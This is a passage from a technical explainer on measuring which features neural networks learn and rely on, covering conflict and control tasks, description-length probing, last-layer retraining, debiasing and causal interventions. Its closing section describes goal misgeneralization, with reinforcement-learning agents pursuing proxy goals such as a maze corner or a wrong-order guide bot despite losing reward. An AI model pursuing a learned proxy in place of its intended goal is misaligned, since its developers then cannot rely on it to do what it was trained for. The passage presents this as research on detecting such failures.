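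Researchers can tell an absent feature from an unused one by freezing the network and retraining only its last layer on data that require the feature. *Facts in Stats* (2025) did this with language models trained on text of low diversity. Retraining the last layer on diverse text did not repair their performance, which suggests that the models had never learned the features they needed. A model first trained on diverse text could perform perfectly even when its last layer was retrained only on low-diversity text. The method can miss features stored in a more complicated form, because the last layer combines activations only in simple ways.

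Asking the model directly is a poor substitute for probing its activations. *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) asked language models for properties of optimization problems and probed their activations for the same properties. The two methods did not give equivalent results.

### Why preference requires two learnable features

Suppose the classifier cannot distinguish code from prose. Its rule *f*(*L*, *T*) can then depend only on *L*, and the only such rule that fits the training set sorts by language. The conflict score will be 100% for language. This doesn't show a preference for language, just as a color-blind person who sorts fruit by shape hasn't shown a preference for shape over color. The score still predicts how this classifier will treat Spanish prose, but it isn't evidence about which feature the classifier would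 have learned to use if it could detect both.

Weak detection can also produce an intermediate score. Imagine a classifier that ignores language and always answers according to text type, which it identifies correctly in a share *r* of passages. Then:

conflict score for language = 1 − *r*

If *r* is 60%, the classifier scores 40% for language and appears to weigh the two features almost evenly, although language has no effect on its answers. A control task can reveal the problem by estimating *r* directly, provided its test passages are about as difficult as those in the conflict set.

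### Controls for every feature

Warstadt and colleagues built their tests, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS), around this requirement. They chose four linguistic features: whether a sentence has an irregular past-tense verb, whether it has an adjective, whether its main verb ends in "-ing", and whether it is structured like "Sue is eager to sleep" or "Sue is likely to sleep". They paired each with each of five surface features: sentence length, capitalization, whether the sentence starts with "the", whether it contains "the", and whether "the" comes before "a". This gave them 20 ambiguous tasks, and they added nine control tasks, one for each feature.

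They tested 13 versions of RoBERTa, a language model derived from BERT. They pretrained three on each of four amounts of text, from one million to one billion words, and added the public version, pretrained on about 30 billion. For each version, they fine-tuned a classifier on every control task and on four variants of every ambiguous task, at three learning rates. (The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the weights.)

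number of runs = 13 × 3 × (9 + 20 × 4) = 3,471

Like the agreement sentences, the test sentences in the control tasks came from new templates. They also used different words when a task depended on vocabulary, as with irregular verbs. Most models still scored close to the maximum, except on adjectives and the "eager"/"likely" distinction, where models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly.

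Warstadt and colleagues dropped a model's results at a given learning rate if its Matthews correlation was below 0.7 on the control for either feature. When the two labels are equally common and have equal error rates, a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to 85% accuracy. After initial experiments, they had already excluded several other features that their models did not represent, including the presence of antonyms, which only the public RoBERTa could learn to detect.

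The cut-off does not remove the effect of weak detection. A model that barely passed the control and always followed the linguistic feature would have a linguistic bias score of about 0.7 instead of 1. Dropping failures also changes which tasks count toward each average, so the smallest models' averages omit many results for adjectives and the "eager"/"likely" distinction. This probably doesn't explain the overall trend, since linguistic bias also rose with pretraining within individual tasks.

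Models could learn some linguistic features after only a million words of pretraining, long before they came to prefer them. The preference also depended on which surface feature competed with the linguistic one. Most models followed the linguistic feature over sentence length, even though they could learn to classify by length. But they strongly preferred capitalization to the linguistic features.

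### Inoculation as a finer measure

Two models that always follow the surface feature both get a linguistic bias score of −1, even if one would stop following it after much less conflicting evidence than the other. To distinguish them, Warstadt and colleagues used *inoculation*, replacing 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training set with conflict examples labeled according to the linguistic feature. They then looked at how much inoculation it took before a model began to favor the linguistic rule over the surface rule.

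| Words of pretraining | Share of conflict examples at which the linguistic rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Not reached at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already in transition at 0% |

Without inoculation, all but the last group clearly preferred surface features, so the original score missed much of the difference between them. In the test of irregular verbs against capitalization, the public RoBERTa needed only ten conflict examples among 10,000 to adopt the verb rule. The models pretrained on a million words eventually stopped using the capitalization rule but never learned to use the verbs. A linguistic bias score can therefore rise from −1 toward zero because a model has stopped using the surface feature, without any sign that it has started using the linguistic one.

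*Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* found that the effect of counterexamples depended on their number, so reporting the number of conflict examples is better than reporting the percentage. One-tenth of a percent is ten examples in a training set of 10,000 but 1,000 in a set of a million, so the same percentage could mean very different treatments.

The conflict examples used in inoculation train the model not to rely on the surface feature, but they may also help it learn to detect the linguistic one. A model that needs many of them may strongly prefer the surface feature, or it may have trouble extracting the linguistic feature. Telling which is true requires a separate measure of how easily the model can extract the linguistic feature.

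### Measuring extraction in bits

High probe accuracy doesn't show that a model represents a feature well, because a powerful probe can learn a feature that the activations barely encode. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) also warns that the results of traditional probes depend heavily on their settings. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This number, the description length, reflects both how accurate the probe becomes and how much data it needs to get there.

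Suppose Alice and Bob both have a model's activations for 1,000 passages, but only Alice knows which passages are code. She sends Bob the labels as follows:

1. Alice sends the first 100 labels without using the activations, at a cost of one bit each.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on those 100 passages. They use the same method and seed, so their probes are identical.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch of labels. If the probe gives the correct label a probability *p*, that label costs −log₂ *p* bits. This is about 0.15 bits at 90%, one bit at 50% and 3.3 bits at 10%.
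4. They retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process until Bob has every label.

Nobody actually sends anything. The researcher trains the probe on larger and larger portions of the data and adds up the costs:

description length = cost of first batch + Σ −log₂ *p*(correct label)

The table compares two features, with invented costs per label.

| Passages | Language | Text type |
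|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 101–200 | 0.1 bits | 0.8 bits |
| 201–400 | 0.05 bits | 0.4 bits |
| 401–1,000 | 0.05 bits | 0.05 bits |
| **Total cost** | **150 bits** | **290 bits** |

By the last batch, the probe predicts both features equally well, so a researcher who looked only at final accuracy might see no difference between them. The total is almost twice as high for text type because the probe needed more examples to learn it.

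Voita and Titov compared accuracy and description length on activations from ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech and to predict tags they had assigned to words at random. A probe can learn random tags only by memorizing them. Probing researchers also call this a control task, but it differs from the single-feature controls in MSGS. At ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to transmit and the real ones took 173. Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy gave the wrong ranking eight times, while description length never did.

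*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that description length still depends on how the probe learns, so comparisons between features are safest with the same probe, training method and amount of data. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) recommends checking, much as Voita and Titov did, whether the probe can substantially compress labels that it could predict only through memorization. If it can, its success on the real feature is suspect.

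### Whether ease of extraction predicts preference

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, used description length to predict how much evidence a classifier needs before it adopts an intended feature. They compared that feature with an unwanted one that usually accompanied it:

relative extractability = description length of unwanted feature / description length of intended feature

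A value above 1 means the intended feature is easier to extract. The counterexamples contained only the unwanted feature and made up between 0% and 50% of the training data.

In a preliminary experiment, a small network classified sequences of ten numbers. The unwanted feature was always the presence of the number 2. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy to extract as the unwanted feature, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training data were counterexamples. When the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, the network kept making errors even with many counterexamples. That feature's description length was about 398 kilobits for 200,000 labels. Sending the labels without a probe would have taken only 200 kilobits, so the probes trained on small samples must often have assigned high probability to the wrong labels.

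The main experiments used 20 pairs of features in English sentences. In one pair, the intended feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the unwanted feature was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned several language models and recorded the smallest share of counterexamples each model needed to classify the test sentences almost perfectly. Models generally needed fewer counterexamples when the intended feature was easier to extract relative to the unwanted one. They needed none for some pairs in which the intended feature was the easier of the two. The rank correlation between the share of counterexamples needed and relative extractability was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2.

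They also tested an older kind of network that starts from fixed word vectors called GloVe. It could learn the intended feature in isolation in only 11 of the 20 pairs, while BERT and T5 could in all 20. In the other nine pairs, the GloVe network's needing many counterexamples is not evidence that it preferred the unwanted feature.

Two details limit what the correlations show. Lovering and colleagues measured description length by fine-tuning the whole model, not by training a probe on fixed activations, so they were using the ease of fine-tuning on one task to predict the result of fine-tuning on a closely related one. Some correlation is therefore unsurprising. The English test sets also had no sentences with the intended feature alone, so a classifier that required both features would have passed. A perfect score shows that the model had started using the intended feature, but not that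 it had stopped using the other.

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that receive higher rewards. They had GPT-2 continue the openings of film reviews and rewarded it for positive or negative text, depending on a feature of the prompt. In one task, they rewarded positive text when the prompt had a high rating, and the word "review" accompanied the high ratings in training. Relative extractability ranged from 0.19 to 5.64 across six tasks.

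Without counterexamples, models earned more reward on conflict prompts when the intended feature was easier to extract. When it was harder to extract, they needed a larger share of counterexamples to earn high reward on prompts with only the unwanted feature. The three tasks with the hardest intended features had relative extractabilities of 0.65, 0.57 and 0.19, and models needed 1%, 5% and 50% counterexamples respectively.

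Training never included prompts with only the intended feature, and results on those prompts were mixed. A model could earn full reward in training by writing positive text only when both features were present, and it would then fail on prompts with the intended feature alone. With the hardest feature and many counterexamples, reward fell sharply even on prompts with both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest the model had learned to always write negative text. They excluded runs that earned little reward on prompts with neither feature, so their results describe successful training better than training in general.

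Lovering and colleagues acknowledged that they had not shown that ease of extraction causes a model to use a feature. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) comes closer by varying how easy a feature is to extract. It compared models trained on the same examples in two languages, spelled out character by character. One model received both languages in lower case, while another received one of them in upper case, so that any single letter identified the language. Models transferred what they had learned from one language to the other more accurately when the language was harder to recognize. This supports a causal effect of ease of extraction, although the study measured transfer between languages, not a choice between competing cues.

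The more recent feature-strength study tested this with a simpler measure, the average distance that a feature shifts the activations. This distance predicted a feature's strength well for probes. For fine-tuned models, the correlation was 0.85 when the researchers measured the shift just before the model answered, but 0.63 when they averaged it over the passage. Planted marks such as a random string of characters influenced fine-tuned models more than their average shift suggests. A feature that seems hard to extract from one set of activations may therefore be easy to extract from another.

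Measuring how much a model has learned overall would not be an adequate replacement. Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, pretrained small models on two artificial datasets. The first had rich background patterns but contained the useful signal in only 10% of its sequences, while the second had simpler patterns and contained the signal in 95%. Models compressed the first dataset better with all three seeds. But when Li changed the background patterns, probes for the useful signal were more accurate on models trained on the second dataset for two of the three seeds.

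### Measuring shape recognition without a competing texture

A vision network's shape bias can rise because the network has become worse at recognizing texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using pairs of images made from the same 16 square patches. The patches might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Both images contain the same patch textures, so a network must use the arrangement to name both animals.

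The Configural Shape Score is the share of image pairs in which the network names both objects correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would get about 1.2% of pairs right (1/9 × 1/9). A network that ignored the arrangement entirely would score zero, because it would give both images the same answer and at most one could be right. Losing sensitivity to texture cannot raise the score unless the network also recognizes the arrangements.

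Doshi and colleagues tested 86 networks. A standard ResNet-50 scored 17%, and the best networks approached the human score. Two vision transformers of the same size had similar accuracy on ImageNet (about 75%) but differed greatly in how well they used shape. The one trained on labeled photographs scored 24%, while the one trained on images with captions scored 78%.

Three methods known to raise shape bias had little or no effect on the Configural Shape Score: training on images with altered textures, training on images designed to cause errors, and keeping only the most active units in each layer. Across all the networks, the score's correlation with shape bias was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. The published scores are all multiples of 1/72, which suggests that the test used 72 pairs. If so, a score of 20% would have a standard error of about five percentage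 points, and the test could miss small improvements from these methods.

Doshi and colleagues tested whether networks could identify objects from just the seams where patches meet, using BagNets, which can combine information only within small areas of an image. BagNets scored between 1% and 6%, despite ImageNet accuracies between 41% and 61%, so the seams alone were not enough. In a transformer that scored 61%, preventing each patch from using information from distant patches sharply reduced the score, especially in the middle layers, while blocking information from nearby patches had little effect.

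The Configural Shape Score also predicted other abilities better than shape bias did. Its correlation with robustness to image noise was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. But the score measures only whether a network recognizes how parts are arranged across a whole object, and it uses images from a single image generator. A network with a low score may still be able to recognize the outline of an individual part.

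### Interpreting a failed control

A model that fails a control task has failed to learn the feature from a particular set of examples, learning rate and amount of training. The failure may be due to wrong labels, or to test sentences that differ too much from the training ones. Warstadt and colleagues applied their cut-off separately at each learning rate because a model can fail at one rate and pass at another. Probing the original activations as well narrows down the explanations.

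| Probe | Fine-tuning on the control task | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The model can learn the feature, so a conflict test can measure preference |
| Succeeds | Fails | The fine-tuning settings are unsuitable |
| Fails | Succeeds | Fine-tuning creates the feature, or the activations hold it in a form that the probe cannot read |
| Fails | Fails | The feature is absent, or both methods need more or better data |

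The amount of training matters most for features that are slow to learn. Wolnitza and Dellen's network took an average of 849 passes through the data to learn the symbols, so a control that stopped after 200 would have made the network seem unable to represent them. A control with 1,000 passes would have succeeded, but a conflict test that stopped after 200 would still have given the network too little time to learn the symbols.

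The developer of the code classifier should therefore run the control with the same number of examples, learning rate and training time as the conflict run. If the control fails under those conditions, the developer can repeat it with more data or longer training to see whether text type is merely hard to learn. No sharp boundary separates a feature that a model cannot learn from one that it learns slowly, and the 0.7 cut-off is a convention. Reporting the control score beside the conflict score would let readers apply a stricter cut-off.

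## Representing a feature without relying on it

A probe can often distinguish code from prose using the activations of a classifier that sorts text only by language. The probe has its own weights, so it can use information that the classifier's output layer barely uses.

### How the output layer leaves a feature out

When there are two labels, the last step of a classifier is a weighted sum. If *x* is the list of activations, *w* the output layer's weights and *b* a constant:

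log-odds of X = *w* · *x* + *b*

Changing a passage from prose to code moves the activations by dB on average and so changes the log-odds by an average of *w* · dB. If *w* is at right angles to dB, that average change is zero, however far apart code and prose are in the activations. A probe can still distinguish them by learning weights that line up with dB.

This can happen even if the angle isn't exactly 90 degrees. Suppose the shift for language has length 3, the shift for text type has length 0.3 and is at right angles to the language shift, and passages scatter around their cell's average with a standard deviation of 0.05. A classifier that assigns each passage to the nearer class average weights each feature by the square of its shift, so text type contributes 0.09 to the score and language contributes 9. With language neutral, the classifier would label code X only 62% of the time.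 But a probe trained to separate code from prose would be about 99.9% accurate, because their averages are six standard deviations apart.

Further training does little to change this once language has reduced the error. With the usual training loss, each example changes the output weights in proportion to:

(*y* − *p*) × *x*

Here *y* is 1 if the correct label is X and 0 if it is Y, and *p* is the probability the classifier gives X. For Spanish code, the error *y* − *p* is 0.5 when the classifier is guessing. Once language supplies 7 nats, the error is about 0.0009, so the same activations produce a change about 550 times smaller. The error also scales the changes to earlier layers, so training then does little to improve their representation of text type. It also does little to erase that representation, because text type always agrees with the label in training and so never causes a mistake.

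### What training does to the losing feature

Training can still weaken a feature that is useful for the task. Hermann and Lampinen tested this in 2020 with artificial images that each had one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colors. When color and shape both predicted the label perfectly, probes could decode color almost perfectly from the trained network, but shape much less well. In some layers of AlexNet, an older image classifier, shape was harder to decode than before training. Learning to represent color better had apparently damaged the representation of shape.

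Training usually suppressed features only partially, and even features unrelated to the label remained decodable above chance. When a feature agreed with the label only some of the time, suppression stayed about the same as agreement increased, until at 90% agreement training made the feature slightly easier to decode.

In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen found that the network did not represent one feature unless it relied on that feature. The inputs were strings of 32 zeros and ones. An easy feature could be computed with a weighted sum, while a harder one required an exclusive-or, which checks whether exactly one of two values is 1. The harder feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network still preferred the easy feature when that feature matched the label 80% of the time.

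Probes could decode the harder feature reliably only when the network relied on it. When it did not, more powerful probes did little better, though probes could decode the value of a single input with about 80% accuracy. The network had kept some of the information needed to compute the feature without combining it. Similarly, a text classifier might represent brackets and line breaks without representing the difference between code and prose.

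### Equal use with unequal representation

In those experiments the features competed to predict one label. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) removed the competition in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by giving each feature its own output. They trained a small network with 32 binary inputs. One output reported the value of one input, and the other reported whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both tasks perfectly, so neither feature mattered more to its behavior.

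The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the network's last hidden layer each feature explained:

*R*² = 1 − (variance left unexplained by the feature / total variance)

The easy feature explained far more of the variation in the network's activations, and its share kept growing long after the network had learned it. When the researchers kept only the two directions along which the activations varied most, the network still got the easy feature right every time, but it was at chance on the hard one and didn't improve until they kept at least four. A plot of the two main directions would show two neat clusters, and someone looking at it might conclude that the network computed only the easy feature.

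Learning order explains part of the gap. The gap narrowed when the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first, and it disappeared when they also counted every pattern of the four inputs behind that feature. Frequency also matters. Features present in 10% of the examples explained less variation than equally difficult ones present in half of them.

To check that these representations affected the output, Lampinen and colleagues calculated the average difference in activations between inputs with and without a feature, then added or subtracted a multiple of it. They could reverse every answer about one feature without changing any answer about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller change to the activations because its two values were closer together. The size of the difference is therefore a poor measure of how much the network uses a feature.

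The size of the shift does affect a new classifier built on the same activations. When the researchers trained one to predict a label that matched both features equally often, it used both about equally if they were unreliable, but relied more on the easy one as they became more reliable. This fits the account of training above, since additional evidence helps more when a classifier still makes many errors. The result also means that pretraining can bias a later conflict test, even if the pretrained model used both features equally well.

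The bias toward easy features has exceptions. ResNets trained to report the color, texture and shape of a single object represented shape most strongly, although they learned color first. With some combinations of training settings, the small networks also slightly favored the harder feature.

### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested whether networks represent features they give too little weight to. They retrained only the last layer, using examples in which the misleading feature no longer predicted the label.

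One of their datasets, Waterbirds, pastes land birds and water birds onto land or water backgrounds. In one version, the background matched the bird in every training image, which made the training set ambiguous. A ResNet-50 trained on this version classified only 38.4% of images correctly in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain gray, the same network's accuracy was 94% for the type of bird it recognized less well. A network trained only on birds against gray scored 95.5%.

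The network had clearly learned to recognize the birds. Its output layer must already have been using them rather than ignoring them, because the researchers had not yet retrained that layer when they tested the gray backgrounds. When the background conflicted with the bird, the background outweighed it. The network had also started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so training on Waterbirds may have contributed little to its ability to recognize them.

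A second experiment avoided both problems. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network from scratch on two-part images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten 0 or 1 above something harder to recognize. When both halves always agreed in training, the network scored 0% in the worst cell of the conflict test. But a new linear classifier trained on its activations could distinguish a 7 from a 9, or a coat from a dress, with high accuracy. It was much less accurate on cars and trucks, so the network had not represented all the harder features well.

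Covering the top half of the image would have been a weaker test. A 1 contains fewer white pixels than a 0, so a blank space looks more like a 1, and the network could still have based its answer on the top half.

Retraining the last layer also worked on standard datasets, whose training data contain a few examples where the two features conflict. The table shows accuracy in the worst group.

| Dataset | Intended feature | Misleading feature | Original network | New last layer |
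|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negative words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | Toxicity | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6% | 70.1% |

The method was less successful at changing a preference for texture. Retraining the last layer of a standard ResNet-50 on images with altured textures raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. Changing the last layer therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the larger increase, and the rest requires changes to earlier layers. Retraining the last layer also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%, so the shape information it used did not fully replace texture.

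*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found that these gains came mainly from a larger share of examples in which the misleading feature failed. Some researchers had found that retraining the last layer helped even when the new examples had the same imbalance between groups as the original training data, which suggested that retraining was useful in itself. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues found no such benefit once they matched the balance properly. Their experiments also did not support their initial hypothesis that ordinary training squeezes the activations for each class toward a single point and that fresh data avoids this.

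Despite this result, the evidence that the model represents the feature still holds, because the new layer can only use information that the frozen activations contain. The result shows that the new layer, like a probe, needs training examples from all four cells.

A network may still represent a feature even when retraining its last layer fails to recover it. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, trained linear classifiers on earlier layers of frozen networks and compared them with a retrained last layer. On handwritten digits whose misleading color changed between training and testing, the classifier on the best earlier layer of a ResNet was 16.8 percentage points more accurate. The advantage was only 1.1 points for a vision transformer, so it depends heavily on the network's design. Where the gap is large, later layers have evidently discarded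 or obscured information that was easy to use earlier.

### How debiasing can strengthen the representation of a bias

Making a model rely less on a feature can make that feature easier to decode. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) studied versions of BERT that too often judged that one sentence implied another when the second repeated words from the first. The copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues tested made the same error.

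To discourage this, one of the debiasing methods uses a second, weaker model that tends to learn only the misleading pattern. It multiplies the main model's loss on each example by:

(1 − *p*_b)^γ

Here *p*_b is the probability that the weak model assigns to the correct answer, and γ sets the strength of the debiasing. With γ = 2, an example gets a weight of 0.01 if the weak model assigns the correct answer a probability of 90%, and 0.49 if it assigns 30%. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples where the misleading pattern does not lead to the correct answer.

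The researchers measured how easily a probe could detect the repeated words. They divided the number of bits needed to send the labels without the activations by the number needed with them. A higher ratio means the feature is easier to extract.

| Version of BERT | Ease of extracting the bias | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | Not applicable |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 6.5% |
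| Most accurate debiased version | 4.7 | 57.6% |

A developer could see from the debiased model's answers that it relied less on repeated words, but one who tested only its activations might conclude that debiasing had made the problem worse. A likely explanation is that a model has to detect repeated words to treat sentences that contain them differently, although Mendelson and Belinkov did not test this directly.

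Increasing γ also made the bias easier to extract, which strengthens the case that debiasing caused the change. Models that resisted the bias better usually represented it more clearly. The correlation was positive in six of the seven combinations of dataset and bias (0.29 to 0.76) and negative in the other (−0.26). Each correlation came from only six to eight models, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any single correlation.

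### Probes and fine-tuning favor different features

In the feature-strength study, the probes and the fine-tuned models learned from the same ambiguous training sets. Their rankings of the 37 features were similar but far from identical, with a rank correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.87 for an earlier set of 21 features. The features added later included planted marks and safety-relevant behavior, on which the methods disagreed most. Probe rankings were almost the same across different language models, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99, but this consistency doesn't guarantee that fine-tuned models will prefer the same features.

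The result also depends on which layer is probed. Language was a strong feature for probes on early and late layers but much weaker in the middle, while argumentative structure had the opposite pattern. A developer who probed two layers of the same model could therefore get different answers about which feature is stronger.

Naming a feature in the prompt made the clearest difference. For example, the researchers told the model to answer X if a passage was dense with specific figures and Y if it had almost none, and to ignore everything else. They compared the results with those from a similar prompt that named no feature. Naming a feature moved the fine-tuned models toward it in the large majority of 1,326 conditions, usually even when that feature had been losing. But the models moved away from some of the strongest features, such as leetspeak, when the prompt named them.

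The same instructions barely affected the probes, even though they came before the passage and could influence its activations. The prompt evidently changed which information the fine-tuned model used to answer much more than how it represented the passage. But the probes averaged activations over the whole passage, so they could have missed a change confined to the point where the model answers.

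### Removing a feature from the activations

These results show that a probe can decode text type from the classifier's activations even when the classifier does not use it. To find out whether the classifier relies on a feature it represents, researchers have to alter the activations and observe the output.

One way is to remove the direction that a probe uses. If *v* is the probe's list of weights, the edited activations are:

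*x*′ = *x* − (*v* · *x* / |*v*|²) *v*

That probe can no longer distinguish the feature's values, but another might succeed using a different direction. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore trained a new probe after each removal and repeated the process until probes were little more accurate than always guessing the most common value. They then tested whether BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

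BERT's word accuracy was about 94% before any removal. The table shows four of the six properties they tested.

| Property removed | Original probe accuracy | Accuracy of guessing the most common value | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 92% | 32% | 62% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 94% | 86% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 94% | 94% |
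| Grammatical relation | 76% | 11% | 7% | 12% |

Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT relies on it. Phrase boundaries were also easy to decode, but removing them did no damage. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage.

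Even the result for phrase boundaries depends on the task. In this test, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, accuracy was 58% before they removed any information. Removing information about where phrases ended lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4. A feature that has no effect on an easy task may therefore have a small effect on a harder one.

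Recent experiments on networks whose task is fully known have also found features that are represented but not used. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets of several types. The correct closing bracket depends on the most recent bracket still open. Probes could also estimate nesting depth, with a correlation of about 0.67 between estimated and true depth, but removing the depth information did not affect accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Blocking the attention link to the bracket that needed closing reduced accuracy by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by 1.4.

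The networks may have made some use of depth. When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the calculation that decides where attention goes, they found that the directions for depth and distance contributed to it. Removing a feature in one way can miss a use that another intervention reveals. The networks had only two layers, and each answer depended on finding a single bracket, so larger models that combine several pieces of information may behave differently.

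A feature that is hard to decode can still affect the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, activations at the objects' positions affected the answer, although probes could barely decode the count from them. In the final layers, probes easily decoded the count from the same positions, but changing those activations no longer affected the answer, apparently because attention had stopped carrying the information to the part of the network that produced the count. Similarly, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that probes succeeded at every layer of Chameleon-7B, a model that processes images and text, while interventions had a strong effect only in a limited region.

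A probe's weights are also an unreliable guide to which parts of a model to alter. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) divided a language model's activations into components and looked for the ones that produced its judgments of whether statements were true. When the components to remove were chosen partly by how active they were, 17.6% of the model's answers changed, nearly three times as many as when they were chosen by how closely they matched the truth probe's weights.

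### When an intervention misleads

Instead of removing text type, the developer could reverse it by adding dB to the activations for Spanish prose. For the nearest-average classifier, this changes the score by:

(dA + dB) · dB = |dB|²

The score rises by 4, from 2.5 to 6.5, when the shifts have lengths 3 and 2 and are at right angles. It rises by only 0.09 when the text-type shift is 0.3. The intervention distinguishes a classifier that relies substantially on text type from one that merely represents it.

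In a deeper network, a change in the output may have another cause. Suppose text type moves the activations along a direction *u* that later layers ignore, while the output depends on a direction *v* along which code and prose do not differ. If a researcher swaps the component along the direction halfway between *u* and *v*, the activations will move equally along both. The output will change because of the movement along *v*, which ordinary changes in text type never cause. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how often such dormant pathways produce misleading results.

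Interventions can also create activations that no ordinary input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that three common methods do this, including adding an average difference like dB, even though the edited networks often gave the expected answers. Elazar and colleagues removed random directions to control for general damage, but a particular edit may do more damage than a random one.

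The opposite error is to conclude that a model doesn't rely on a feature when later parts of the network have compensated for the edit. The classifier may normally use text type but switch to other evidence once the researcher removes that feature, so the answer stays the same. A change in log-odds can reveal some of these cases, but not if the compensation is complete.

The developer can check an intervention against ordinary inputs by rewriting Spanish prose passages as Spanish code on the same topics. If adding dB to the original activations changes the log-odds about as much as rewriting the passages does, the intervention probably captures the normal effect of text type. A much larger change may mean that the intervention acts through a dormant pathway. If the change is much smaller, the network may encode text type elsewhere, or the rewriting may have changed something else, such as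 the number of Spanish words.

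## Testing which goal a reinforcement-learning agent pursues

Suppose developers use reinforcement learning to train an agent, a mouse in a computer game. They reward it for reaching a piece of cheese that is nearly always in the same corner of a maze. Going to the corner earns almost as much reward as seeking the cheese, so the trained mouse may do either. Mazes with the cheese in the corner correspond to the ambiguous training set, and mazes with the cheese elsewhere form the conflict set.

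A classifier always gives some label, but a mouse can get stuck and reach neither target, or it can visit both. A conflict test for goals has to allow for these outcomes, and for the possibility that one target is much farther away than the other.

### Wrong goals and lost skills

In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations and contrasted it with capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible. "Goal" here describes behavior. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, attribute a goal to a model if it performs the corresponding task well, whether or not it represents that goal internally.

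One of their examples shows both failures in one agent. It had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following a bot that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they substituted a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully around obstacles and did worse than if it had stood still, even though it could observe that it was losing reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that improving an agent's planning may therefore reduce failures of capability but make goal misgeneralization worse.

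Langosco and colleagues' formal definition has two conditions: the agent earns little reward in the new situation, and its path is more probable for a goal-directed agent than for an undirected one. They calculated these probabilities in a small grid. An agent that went to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for one that had memorized a route and got lost from a new starting point. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also notes that the definition doesn't specify how little reward counts as low.

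Shah and colleagues add that the agent must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation, if necessary after a little further training. Like a control task, this condition helps rule out inability as the explanation for the agent's behavior. If a mouse cannot find cheese in the middle of a maze, going to the corner instead does not show that it prefers the corner.

### What the coin-collecting agent pursued

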